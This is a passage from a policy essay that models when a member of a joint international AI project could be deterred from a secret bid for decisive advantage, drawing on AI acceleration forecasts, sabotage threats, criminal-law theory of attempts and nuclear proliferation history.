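If its partners cut off its chip supply, a defector would depend on a "software-only" acceleration, in which AI keeps improving AI programs on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible. Better AI provides more research labour, but testing ideas still requires experiments, which need chips.

A little algebra shows where they disagree. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles AI software quality r times, and each doubling of AI labour doubles current research effort a times. If AI labour grows in step with software quality, each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up only if a is greater than 1/r.

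Suppose r is 1.2. If computing power is no constraint, a is 1 and each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. If scarce computing power reduces a to 0.5, each doubling takes 26% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take about 12 months without the constraint and 25 months with it, so the partners would have about twice as long to notice and respond.

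The speed-up at Anthropic does not show which case is closer to the truth. Suppose that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast and that computing power has stayed fixed. If research effort is the geometric mean of labour and computing power, √(labour × computing power), then a equals 0.5. AI would have multiplied research labour by about 2.9, and a hundredfold increase in labour would make research ten times as fast. If effort is instead the harmonic mean of the two, which the scarcer input drags down more, AI would have multiplied labour by about 5.7. The acceleration would then be nearly over, because no further increase in labour could bring the total speed-up above 2.

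Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, reaches a similar conclusion. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra labour makes little difference unless computing power also grows faster. It does not rule out bottlenecks that appear later, which Davidson always found the most plausible kind. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so progress could slow if a developer could not keep making its training runs larger.

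Fully automating AI research could matter even if progress never becomes self-accelerating, since Davidson expects it to make progress two to three times as fast. But the automated researchers would need chips to run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. A defector with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide them between running its automated researchers and running the experiments they designed.

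### Disagreement among forecasters

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's findings were unlikely under their own model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%.

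When the forecasters kept only the model's runs that matched the new figure, the median date for the automated researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong, which is a reason to trust its corrected dates less.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to a September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). But AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in code and experiments, according to the same post.

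Ege Erdil, formerly a researcher at Epoch AI, expects a much longer wait. In a November debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Davidson is in between, and thinks whether progress accelerates "could go either way".

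The forecasts use different definitions, but the gap between them is too wide for that to explain. A government that believed Lifland and colleagues might see its best chance for a bid in the next two years, while one that believed Erdil could expect well over a decade of benefits from membership in the joint project. Agreement among the more bullish forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks, since Davidson and Lifland's team both changed their minds mainly because of the same redacted METR report.

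### How large a lead would be

Public models roughly indicate the size of national leads today. In 2025 the policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney judged that the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI, and used this to question whether either could gain a decisive advantage. As of December 2026, the best downloadable models are Chinese, and they are still some months behind the strongest public American ones.

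However, comparing public models can miss much of a lead. Mowshowitz quotes Wildeford's observation that the recent acceleration is visible only when the comparison includes the stronger models that companies have not released. A state planning a bid would have even more reason to keep its best models to itself.

The members of a joint project would start with the same models, so a defector would start with no lead. Suppose the project held everyone to the pace of progress before October 2025, and a defector secretly worked as fast as METR thinks Anthropic does now. After six months, the defector would be six months ahead, or two to 12 months ahead across METR's range of uncertainty. In Gan's model, cooperation is ruled out if a six-month lead is decisive, and can last about a year if a decisive lead takes 12 months. Both leads fall within the two-to-12-month range.

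These figures probably overstate the defector's chances. Anthropic is one of the world's best AI developers and does not have to hide its work from inspectors, as a defector would. The partners could also use the same AI researchers to speed up as soon as they discovered the breach.

#### Chips and ideas

How well the partners could catch up depends on whether AI progress comes mainly from ideas or from computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is fewer than outsiders had usually estimated.

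This makes inspection harder. About 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in three months at 40% of their top speed. A state with a few very large data centres could try to pass off a run of that size as ordinary work. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding better algorithms takes many experiments in addition to the final training run, and hiding them all would be harder than hiding a single run.

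Partners with more chips could make up for some of a defector's lead in algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a model would need about a sixth as much computing power a year from now as it does today. At that rate, a defector with a quarter of the project's chips would need a lead of more than seven months in algorithms just to match partners who pooled the other three quarters. If the defector used AI to improve its algorithms twice as fast, it could gain this lead in about seven months of secret work. The partners' advantage in chips would protect them only if they discovered that work within those seven months.

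Ideas and models also leak. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a laggard can train its own system on the outputs of a rival's model, or steal the model outright. The paper puts AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level cybersecurity scale. Only level five can keep out a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

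A secret programme would close off the easier of these routes, because outsiders cannot query a model that its owner never releases. The partners could still resort to theft if they knew there was something to steal. Theft could also help the defector. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company built an automated researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A thief needs enough chips and skill to use what it steals, but this requirement matters less among members of a joint project, who would have both.

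### Whether the lead would be decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), defends this assumption in more detail. They argue that a state could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one by fully automating AI research. Superhuman scientists and engineers could then design new weapons, such as better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, and the state could field each one before its rivals had countered the previous one. Hendrycks and Khoja think that this speed matters more than any particular weapon, and that it might even undermine nuclear deterrence.

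Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a gap would open. AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country whose AI was at level 15, but not one at level 29. They also argue that military strength depends on large numbers of weapons, so slow progress in robotics could hold back a state with excellent designs. A country that feared being left behind could steal its rival's models or sabotage its rival's data centres before the gap became too wide.

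Their most interesting objection is that an intelligence explosion makes it harder for anyone to stay in control of AI. The faster AI improves, the less time its makers have to check each new system, and a state that loses control of its AI has no advantage over anyone. Rapid improvement could therefore produce a decisive lead, but it would also turn some apparent successes into catastrophes. In the sanction calculations, this lowers p and raises d, the probability of catastrophe.

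Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim that any of this is conclusive. In their illustrative table, they reduce the payoff from racing alone only from 4 to 3, the same as the payoff from mutual restraint. A state slightly more confident of success would still prefer to race.

#### Surviving nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to domination. In IAPS's analysis of AI deterrence, Delaney argues that even an early superintelligence might struggle to disable a rival's arsenal. States can protect their nuclear command systems from most cyberattacks by disconnecting them from outside networks. An attacker might try other methods, such as jamming missile launchers with tiny drones, but would probably miss some launchers. If a rival had 600 warheads and the attack disabled 95% of them, 30 would be left. The attacker would also have to prepare the attack without provoking a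 strike.

According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, a state has a decisive advantage only if it has reduced the damage it can expect from retaliation to a level it could accept. The paper cites Coates, who concludes that the technical conditions make this unlikely even for the only state with powerful AI.

This is a strong reason to doubt that a bid for world domination would succeed, but it is less reassuring for a joint project than it seems. Once a state could withstand trade measures and chip cutoffs, its partners could threaten it only with nuclear weapons, and few governments would start a nuclear war because another state had broken an agreement on AI. Members without nuclear weapons could not make that threat. A defector that mainly wanted to escape economic punishment would therefore have better odds of success than one that wanted to rule the world, though its prize would be smaller.

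### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is the threat of sabotage that makes a bid less likely to succeed, rather than punishing the defector afterwards. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur can stay anonymous, because a government that expects its data centres to fail has less reason to build them, whoever is responsible.

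A state trying to stop a rival's bid could begin with cyberattacks, move on to covert damage to power lines and cables, and launch missiles only as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is vulnerable to all of these attacks because its data centres are huge and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, its chip supply chain is fragile, and protecting everything would take time and money that a state in a race could not spare.

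Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state, since a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. This objection applies less to a joint project, because a member that does not start a secret programme keeps access to the shared models, which it may lose if it starts one and fails.

MAIM may also weaken over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites to reduce the need for large data centres, so sabotage could delay a determined state but not stop it for good. Sabotage also risks war, especially if cybersecurity improves so much that only missiles would work.

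Timing is another weakness. If AI could go from automated research to superintelligence within days or weeks, as the critic David Abecassis fears, rivals could not react in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put that transition at months to years. Delaney adds that a very slow transition would also make sabotage unlikely, because rivals would expect to keep up.

#### Delaney's estimates

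Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims about a rivalry in which the United States leads and China responds:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
- If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war (about 60%).

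Multiplying the three gives Delaney's estimate of about a 25% chance that threats or acts of sabotage keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone.

Even in the other 75% of cases, an American bid could fail for technical reasons, end in catastrophe, or produce a lead that was not decisive. The 70% is also an estimate of what China will believe, and China could be wrong. Delaney describes the 25% as the chance of a delay of at least six months, but his second claim already includes a delay of that length. By his numbers, the chance of the delay alone is 70% × 60%, or 42%. The 25% is lower because it also includes his last claim, that the United States gives in.

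For a joint project, the 42% is the more useful figure. If a member's bid would otherwise have a 40% chance of success, and a six-month delay would always ruin it, a 42% chance of sabotage would lower its odds to 23%. Former partners might be more likely to act than China is in Delaney's scenario, because the defector would have broken a promise to them and inspectors might have told them where its data centres were. But they might also be allies who would never bomb one another.

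### How widely the odds can range

A bid's odds of success depend on whether AI research accelerates itself, whether the defector can then build and keep a large lead, and whether that lead proves decisive. The probabilities in the table are illustrative. Each assumes that the answer in the row above is yes, so multiplying them gives the overall odds.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research strongly accelerates itself | 20% | 50% | 80% |
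| The defector gains a large lead and keeps it | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| The lead is decisive | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Success odds (p) | 0.4% | 8% | 39% |

An informed person could defend any of these answers, yet the highest result is about a hundred times the lowest. With the values from the earlier worked example, the results in the low and middle columns are below 9%, the point at which a member would defect if there were no sanction. The result in the high column is above 33%, beyond which no later punishment can deter defection. With the payoffs in Gan's main example, the break-even odds are 68%, so the member would be better off staying in the project even at the odds in the high column.

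Moderate answers to all three produce low odds, which is some comfort to the partners, but they would be wrong to treat 8% as a safe central estimate. If a government in the middle column became convinced that a large lead would certainly be decisive, it would put its odds of success at 20%. The table also leaves out bids that succeed without a strong acceleration, for instance because the partners hold back for years while a secret programme continues at the normal pace.

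### The defector's own estimate

A member decides whether to defect based on its own estimate of the odds of success, even if its evidence is poor. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that a rival may be unsure whether AI can provide a decisive advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy its adversaries. A potential defector would have similar doubts about its own prospects, and its partners might be able to strengthen those doubts.

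Governments also differ in what they believe about the technology. Delaney observes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models, the current kind of AI, will lead to superintelligence. A government that shared this doubt would think its bid unlikely to succeed, and might stay in a joint project under sanctions too weak to deter a more enthusiastic member from leaving. It could also change its mind quickly after a striking result.

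The partners may not know when that happens. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers speed up. A government would want the same information before deciding whether to make a bid. The United States could demand it from its own companies, and Mowshowitz has urged Congress to ask for the full METR report. Its partners in a joint project would see only the public version unless the project gave them a right to more. They might set their sanctions to deter a member with an 8% chance of success when that member, having read the redacted parts, believed its chance was 40%.

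## Whether the threat holds once a bid has begun or failed

The partners would announce their sanctions before anyone defected, but would have to impose them after a secret programme had begun or failed. By then, a defector that faces ruin if it stops has every reason to keep going. Partners who promised an embargo may prefer to regain the defector's chips, researchers and trade, and a member that expects them to relent will discount the threat from the start.

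### The case for punishing failed attempts

According to an old objection, punishing failed attempts deters nobody, because people who set out to commit a crime expect to succeed and only the penalty for success can influence them. If this were right, ordinary sanctions could not deter defection from a joint project, because the project has no penalty for a successful bid.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that punishing attempts can deter people whom the penalty for the completed crime does not, according to *§ 27.04 Punishing Attempts*, part of a criminal law textbook. A would-be murderer may expect a well-planned killing to go undetected, and so ignore the penalty for murder, but still fear being arrested if the attempt fails. A bid for decisive advantage is an extreme case of this, as treason is, because success puts the offender beyond punishment, so the offender has only the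 penalty for a failed attempt to fear.

*Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (Shavell 1990) argues that punishing attempts deters by raising an offender's chance of suffering a penalty. Suppose that half of all thefts fail and that the police catch one thief in five, whether or not the theft succeeds. Someone planning a theft then faces a 10% chance of punishment if courts punish only successful thieves, and a 20% chance if they punish failed ones too. Shavell adds that this costs little compared with catching more successful offenders. For a member whose bid has a 30% chance of success, certain punishment for failure raises the chance of being punished from zero to 70%.

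Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, explains that the effect is strongest when an attempt takes a long time, needs a lot of preparation or often fails, because the police are then more likely to catch someone during it. A bid that required new data centres and a year of secret training would meet all of these conditions, but one that relied on a single algorithmic breakthrough and a few weeks of computing might meet none.

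Laws against attempts also give the police authority to step in before anyone is hurt, as the textbook points out. If an agreement banned only the finished system, the partners would have no agreed grounds for cutting off a defector's chips while doing so could still affect the outcome.

The objection still partly holds for a government that feels nearly certain its bid will succeed, because such a government would give little weight to a sanction imposed if the bid failed.

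### How large the penalty should be

According to Shavell, a court with full information can work out how much harm an attempt could have done and impose the same sanction as for causing that harm. Bad aim does not make a gunman less dangerous at the moment of firing. A court with imperfect information should do the same, but it must also estimate how likely the attempt was to succeed. Failure is evidence for that estimate, because failed attempts are on average less dangerous than successful ones.

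How much a failure should lighten the sanction depends on how far the attempt had got. In Shavell's examples, someone who is interrupted after putting a lethal dose in a victim's drink should get little reduction in punishment, but if the police stop a person leaving a drugstore with poison, there is real doubt about whether that person would have used it. Partners investigating a failed AI programme could use its computing logs and trained models to judge how far it had got. A member that had only stockpiled chips would deserve a lighter sanction than one whose system was a month from overtaking the project's.

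Some attempts could never have worked. Shavell sees no reason to punish someone who sticks pins in a voodoo doll, but would punish someone who shoots a dummy after mistaking it for an enemy, because shooting at things that look like people usually does harm. A secret programme that fails because AI research yields little for anyone is more like the shot at the dummy, since nobody could have known in advance that the research would yield so little. Excusing such failures would also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example with steep and flat returns to research, 79% of shortfalls happened when returns were flat, so partners who excused these would punish only about a fifth of failed bids.

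Shavell warns that a penalty set just high enough to cancel the offender's expected gain fails if the court underestimates that gain even slightly. Suppose an act brings the offender $1,000 and does $1,000,000 of harm. If the court estimates the gain at $950 and sets the penalty to match, the offender still profits by $50. A penalty based on the harm would deter even if the court's estimate of the harm were far too low.

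The deterrence condition for one-decision models has the same weakness, because it gives the smallest sanction that offsets the temptation. In the worked example, deterring a member with a 30% chance of success takes a sanction of 0.66, if the sanction is certain to be imposed. If the member privately thinks its chance is 35%, the sanction must be 0.88, which is more than the 0.8 that a failed defector could lose. Basing the sanction on the harm would avoid this error, but the harm of living under a partner's decisive advantage is so great that it would justify taking everything from every failed defector. That rule deters bids most strongly but gives the least control over a bid once it has begun.

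### A defector with nothing left to lose

Sanctions discourage people from offending. They also influence which harmful acts undeterred individuals choose, according to *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, an effect economists call marginal deterrence. If kidnapping carries the same penalty as kidnapping and murder together, a kidnapper has no legal reason to spare the victim.

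Suppose a member has begun a secret programme and the partners have threatened to take everything from any defector that does not succeed. On the scale used earlier, losing everything is worth 0, staying in the project 1 and success 3. Stopping now means punishment, so it is worth 0. Continuing with a 20% chance of success is worth 0.6, so the defector continues, and it would do so even with a 1% chance.

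The partners would have to leave this defector with 0.6 to make stopping as attractive as continuing. They would have to leave it with 0.3 if its chance of success were 10%, and with 1, as much as if it had never defected, if its chance were one in three. If its chance is higher than that, even a full pardon will not stop it.

Total punishment also encourages dangerous methods. Suppose the defector can choose between two research plans:

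| | Chance of success | Chance of shortfall | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful plan | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Reckless plan | 20% | 50% | 30% |

If the defector loses everything when its bid falls short, it has no reason to prefer that outcome to catastrophe, since it values both at 0. The careful plan is then worth 0.3 and the reckless one 0.6. If the defector keeps 0.8 after falling short, the careful plan is worth 1.02 and the reckless one 1.0. The plans are equal when it keeps 0.75, so in this example any sanction above 0.05 makes the reckless plan the better choice for a defector that has already started. A government that considered human extinction far worse than its own ruin would not need the prospect of keeping something after failure to choose the careful plan. If it valued catastrophe at −5, the reckless plan would be worth −0.9 even under total punishment.

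The partners could instead scale the sanction to the defector's conduct, reserving the harshest penalties for programmes that deceived inspectors, stole the project's models or skipped safety tests. Shavell notes that varying the chance of detection can also help discourage worse conduct, for instance if the police devote more effort to finding kidnappers who kill. The partners could likewise announce that they would search hardest for programmes that showed signs of active concealment. If neither the penalty nor the search effort depended on conduct, a defector that expected the maximum penalty might as well hide its work as thoroughly as it could.

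A defector whose first bid has failed may also try again. Shavell's remedy is a higher penalty for a second attempt, such as five years in prison for a first attempt and ten for harm done on the second. This deters a second attempt only if the first punishment leaves the defector with enough to lose. Suppose a second bid has a 10% chance of success and an expected value of 0.3, and the defector would lose everything if it failed. The defector would try again if the first punishment had left it with 0.2, but not if it had left it with 0.5.

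There is some evidence that graded penalties influence criminals. In *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017) combined sentencing data for a representative sample of US prison inmates with measures of maximum punishment and monitoring costs across states over 50 years. Where sanctions rose more steeply with the severity of the crime, crimes tended to be less severe. This is a correlation among individual offenders in settled legal systems, so it makes the effect plausible but is weak evidence of how strongly graded penalties would influence a government.

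Shavell points out that graded penalties can rise steeply only if they start low, and the lowest penalties may then be too weak to deter lesser acts. In a joint AI project, the lesser act is starting a secret programme, which is the step the partners most want to prevent.

### Terms for early withdrawal

The eighteenth-century penal reformer Cesare Beccaria thought that attempts should carry lighter penalties than completed crimes, so that people partway through an attempt had a reason to stop. Shavell replies that courts can do this more precisely by being lenient with people who stop voluntarily, while still imposing the full penalty on people whom the police interrupt. If stopping brings no penalty and being interrupted brings the maximum, an offender has a strong reason to stop.

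However, a guaranteed exit makes starting a secret programme more attractive. Suppose a member that starts one will learn after a few months whether its odds of success are 10% or 50%, with each equally likely. If it carries on and fails, its partners take everything from it. The expected value of carrying on is 0.3 at 10% odds and 1.5 at 50%. The table shows how the member's choices depend on what the partners let it keep if it withdraws.

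| Kept after withdrawal | Does it withdraw if its odds are poor? | Value of starting | Does it start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.90 | No |
| 0.4 | Yes | 0.95 | No |
| 0.8 | Yes | 1.15 | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 1.25 | Yes |

If a defector gets no leniency for withdrawing, starting a bid is worth less than the 1 that a member gets by staying loyal, so a well-informed member does not start. A full pardon for withdrawal raises the value of starting to 1.25, because the member can learn its odds without penalty and continue only if they are good. Terms that leave a withdrawing defector with more than 0.3 but less than 0.5 give it a reason to stop when its odds are poor without making it worthwhile to start.

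These moderate terms are useful when deterrence has already failed. A government might misjudge its odds and start a bid, or its intelligence service might start one without permission. If the harshest penalty would be enough to deter a bid, the partners can offer some leniency and still deter it, though the safe range may be narrow and they would have to guess where it lies. Being too generous is the riskier mistake while members are still undecided about defecting, but being too harsh is riskier when the partners suspect that a programme is already running.

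Offering defectors terms for withdrawing would end only the programmes least likely to succeed, because a defector that learned its odds were 50% would refuse even a full pardon.

#### Confession before discovery

Partners can encourage defectors to come forward without giving up much deterrence. In Shavell's example, offenders have a 50% chance of being caught and fined $100, so their expected fine is $50. If those who report themselves are fined $49.99, confessing is slightly better than waiting, and the expected penalty for the offence hardly changes.

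Suppose a member ran a secret trial, found poor returns and stopped. If it sees a 30% chance that inspectors will later discover the trial and impose a sanction of 0.6, it expects to lose 0.18. A penalty of 0.17 for confessing should therefore lead it to confess. One benefit of confession that Shavell lists is that early news can limit the damage, as when a company reports a toxic leak while there is still time to contain it. In a joint project, the partners would learn about a hidden data centre and could secure its models before anyone stole them.

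The partners would have to distinguish a member that chose to abandon its bid from one that withdrew because it expected to be caught. Shavell's scheme assumes that courts can tell abandoned attempts from interrupted ones. A member that learned it would be inspected the next morning could announce its withdrawal that evening. The partners could limit leniency to members that came forward before any inquiry began, but they would then have to keep the early stages of their inquiries secret.

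Abandoning a secret AI programme also differs from abandoning most crimes, because the state still has trained models, research results and experienced staff. If it could keep all of these, it could withdraw, receive the lighter penalty and resume later from a better position. The terms of withdrawal would therefore have to include handing over the models and research records to the project. The researchers would still remember what they had learned, so sharing the results with every member may be the best available remedy.

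### Whether the partners would punish a failed defector

Once a bid has failed, the sanction can no longer prevent it. The partners then have to decide whether to harm themselves by punishing a state that might be more useful as a member, and both sides may gain by striking a new bargain. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties could never all do better by cancelling a punishment it requires. An agreement that answers a single defection with permanent racing is not renegotiation-proof, because everyone would prefer to resume cooperation.

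Suppose exclusion would leave a failed defector with a payoff of 0.2 and its partners with a combined payoff of 0.9. Unconditional readmission would leave the defector with 0.8 and the partners with 1. Both sides prefer readmission, which produces a total gain of 0.7. If one side can compensate the other with money, chips or research, how much deterrence survives depends on how they divide that gain.

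| Bargain after the shortfall | What the defector keeps | Effective sanction | Break-even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional readmission | 0.8 | 0 | 9% |
| The two sides split the gain equally | 0.55 | 0.25 | 18% |
| The partners take the whole gain | 0.2 | 0.6 | 29% |

The threat can survive renegotiation. If readmission leaves the defector as badly off as permanent exclusion would have, the partners can readmit it and still deter defection equally well. The terms depend on who has the stronger bargaining position after a failed bid, so a government considering a bid has to predict who that will be, and it may expect to have the advantage itself. Governments have relented before, for instance by lifting sanctions they had imposed after nuclear tests.

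Barrett's work on environmental treaties supports building the right incentives into the agreement from the start. Gan summarises Barrett as arguing that such treaties work when their terms are self-enforcing, meaning that each country joins and complies out of its own interest. The punishment clause should meet the same standard, because a country that has to hurt itself to punish a former partner is likely to look for an excuse not to.

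#### What weakens the partners' resolve

A failed defector may still have a partial lead. If its models are the best in the world, excluding it also cuts the partners off from those models, and the partners' companies will lobby for access. The defector may also have made discoveries that would make the joint project safer or more productive. It could offer these in exchange for a pardon, and the offer would be most valuable when the bid had come closest to success.

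This reverses the order of penalties that Shavell recommends, because the partners become least likely to punish the most dangerous failures. Suppose they would punish 90% of clear failures but only 30% of near misses. If half of all failures are near misses, the average chance of punishment is 60%. But a defector whose bid is under way can lower its chance of punishment from 90% to 30% by getting close enough to its goal for the failure to be a near miss, so it has a reason to continue even if it no longer expects to win.

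Each partner would also like the others to bear the cost of an embargo. States outside the project could take over the partners' trade with the defector, so the embargo would hurt the defector less while the partners who kept to it would lose no less money.

#### What strengthens it

A defector that has spent heavily on a programme that produced little is easier to punish, because the partners lose little by excluding it and it has few means of retaliation. But it also has less to lose, so its weakness can make a sanction both more credible and smaller.

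The choice of sanction matters more, since the partners can settle it in advance. Shavell distinguishes fines, which mostly transfer money, from imprisonment, which uses up resources. Courts should therefore take as much as they can in fines before they add prison. If someone with $30,000 faces a fine of $20,000 and two years in prison, society would do better with a fine of $30,000 and a shorter sentence that deters equally well. In a joint project, the equivalent of a fine would be keeping the defector's share of the project's revenue or confiscating assets it had deposited with its partners when it joined. The partners profit from such a sanction, so they have no reason to give it up for little in return. An embargo is closer to imprisonment, and the partners should use one only after they have taken all they can through transfers.

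A period of penance could also reward the partners for punishing. The defector would stop frontier development and open its data centres while the partners carried on, and would then return as a full member. In the repeated game from *Playing Against the Machine*, with mutual defection set at 0, each round of cooperation is worth 13 and a lone defector gets 20. If the offender cooperates for one round while the wronged player defects, the wronged player gets 20 rather than the 13 it would get by forgiving immediately. The offender should accept if it loses less in that round than the 52 points it can expect from the cooperation that follows. In a joint AI project, though, the defector might refuse because the partners would gain ground during the penance, especially if it feared that they would use their lead against it.

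Concern for reputation can lead the partners to punish a defector even when doing so hurts them too. Shavell notes that people who are unsure how likely punishment is should raise their estimate after being punished. Other members can learn in the same way by watching how the partners treat a defector. Suppose these members think the partners are equally likely to be firm, and punish 90% of failed defectors, or soft, and punish 20%. The threat's credibility is then 55%. If the partners punish the first defector, the other members should raise their estimate to 77%. If the partners relent, it should fall to 28%. With a sanction of 0.6, the break-even odds for the remaining members are 25% after punishment and 15% after relenting. In a project with many members, that difference could justify an expensive embargo. In a project between only two states, the defector is the only other member who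 could learn from the punishment.

The partners could also try to make their response automatic, as in Young's proposal for a cutoff within 72 hours of a verified violation. Automatically excluding a defector from shared models would be fairly easy, because the project controls access to them. But whoever built the system could switch it off, and a strong defector would ask them to.

### When a return to racing is credible

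Resuming the race is the most dangerous sanction, and it needs a separate test because partners who carry it out put themselves at risk along with the defector. Gan works out when they would do so, using a two-country agreement game in which one country has secretly resumed development and the other has just found out. The second country can't recover the money it has spent on monitoring, so it compares only the future results of restarting its own programme and racing, or continuing to wait while its rival breaks out.

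Restarting lets it compete for a share of strategic control, but it has to pay for development and accept a higher risk of catastrophe. It restarts if:

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y

p₂ is the probability of catastrophe if both countries advance, and p₁ is the probability if only one does. Z is the value of full strategic control, χ is the share of control the country expects from a contested race, and Y is the value of survival apart from control. Developing AI costs c and pausing costs d. The left side is the strategic value the country recovers, weighted by its chance of survival. The right side is the extra development cost plus the extra danger to everything else the country values.

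In Gan's main example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4, or 1.2. The right side is (0.8 − 0.2) + (0.4 − 0.2) × 1, or 0.8. Restarting is better by 0.4, so the threat is credible.

A country would restart only if it expected a large enough share of control, χ, from a contested race. With the other values unchanged, it would be indifferent at a share of one third and would rather wait if it expected less. Gan models only two countries, but the condition suggests a difficulty for a larger project. If four partners each expected a quarter of control, none would restart alone, even though together they might easily outmatch the defector. They would need to agree beforehand to race as a bloc and share the result.

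#### Why a more dangerous race weakens the threat

That example uses catastrophe risks as governments perceive them, which are much lower than the risks in the scenario behind Gan's model of AI development. In the scenario, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, while cooperating through the full 36 months carries a 2.3% risk. Gan finds that with these risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout. Its threat to restart is therefore empty, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower.

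With these payoffs, a country never restarts if a race carries more than a 70% risk. At an 80% risk, for example, racing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2, where 0.8 is the development cost. Even if the rival's breakout alone were just as risky, waiting would be worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.2, or 0, because it saves most of that cost. If a lone breakout is less dangerous than a race, waiting is worth more and the limit is below 70%.

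Safety research changes this during the pause. Both countries keep learning how to make AI systems safer, so a later race would be easier to survive. In Gan's calculation, the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. The shrinking response window still ends cooperation at month 10.4, assuming the baseline cost of monitoring. In this case, the agreement can therefore hold only between those two points, a period of little more than four months.

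Cooperation can still break down early when AI development is safer. Gan also considers a case in which full-speed development by one country carries a 25% risk of catastrophe and a race between two carries 28%. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but the countries gain less by cooperating and will pay less for monitoring. Cooperation lasts only until month 0.1 at the baseline monitoring cost, and until month 5.3 at half that cost. The threat to race works best at intermediate levels of danger, where countries want to avoid a race but would still join one if cooperation broke down.

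A government that dreaded foreign domination more than Gan assumes would restart at higher levels of risk, but the first six months still matter for how an agreement should begin. If the members believed that an immediate race would probably kill everyone, they could not rely on the threat of racing when the pause started. They might do better to do some joint safety research before the pause, or to begin with sanctions that add no danger of their own, such as chip cutoffs and the loss of deposited assets.

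Those measures would have to stop the programme or persuade the defector to abandon it. In Gan's game, a country that starts a secret programme cannot stop before the outcome, but a real defector could. If the partners were too frightened to race, they would have to offer the defector terms for stopping that it preferred to its remaining chance of success.

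## The record of nuclear weapons programmes

Governments have faced a similar choice over whether to build nuclear weapons. A weapons programme is expensive and can fail, but a state that succeeds becomes much harder to attack. Other states have threatened sanctions and bombing in response to such programmes, and have sometimes carried out their threats. A first bomb gives a state far less than a decisive advantage, but no closer example has as long a record.

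### How many programmes succeeded

In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counted 31 states that had at least explored building nuclear weapons, 17 that had launched a programme and 10 that had acquired deliverable weapons. The ten are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. No state has joined them since. South Africa dismantled its weapons and Russia succeeded the Soviet Union, which leaves nine nuclear powers in December 2026.

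These totals depend on coding rules. Under the widely used rules of Singh and Way (2004), a state explores nuclear weapons if its leaders authorise a study of the option or link nuclear research to defence agencies. It pursues them once it does more, such as deciding at cabinet level to build a bomb or developing technology that has no other use. It acquires them when it explodes or assembles a complete device.

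By Bleek's count, 59% of the 17 states that launched a programme succeeded. The political scientists Bas and Coe instead count a restarted programme as a new attempt, which gives Iraq and Iran three each and North Korea two. Adding those five extra attempts to Bleek's count lowers the success rate to roughly 45%.

Both figures probably overstate a new programme's odds of success. Nine of the ten successful states had begun by the mid-1970s, when would-be nuclear powers faced fewer threats. States that expect to fail also tend not to start a programme, which leaves them out of the figures.

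### Waiting until success seems near

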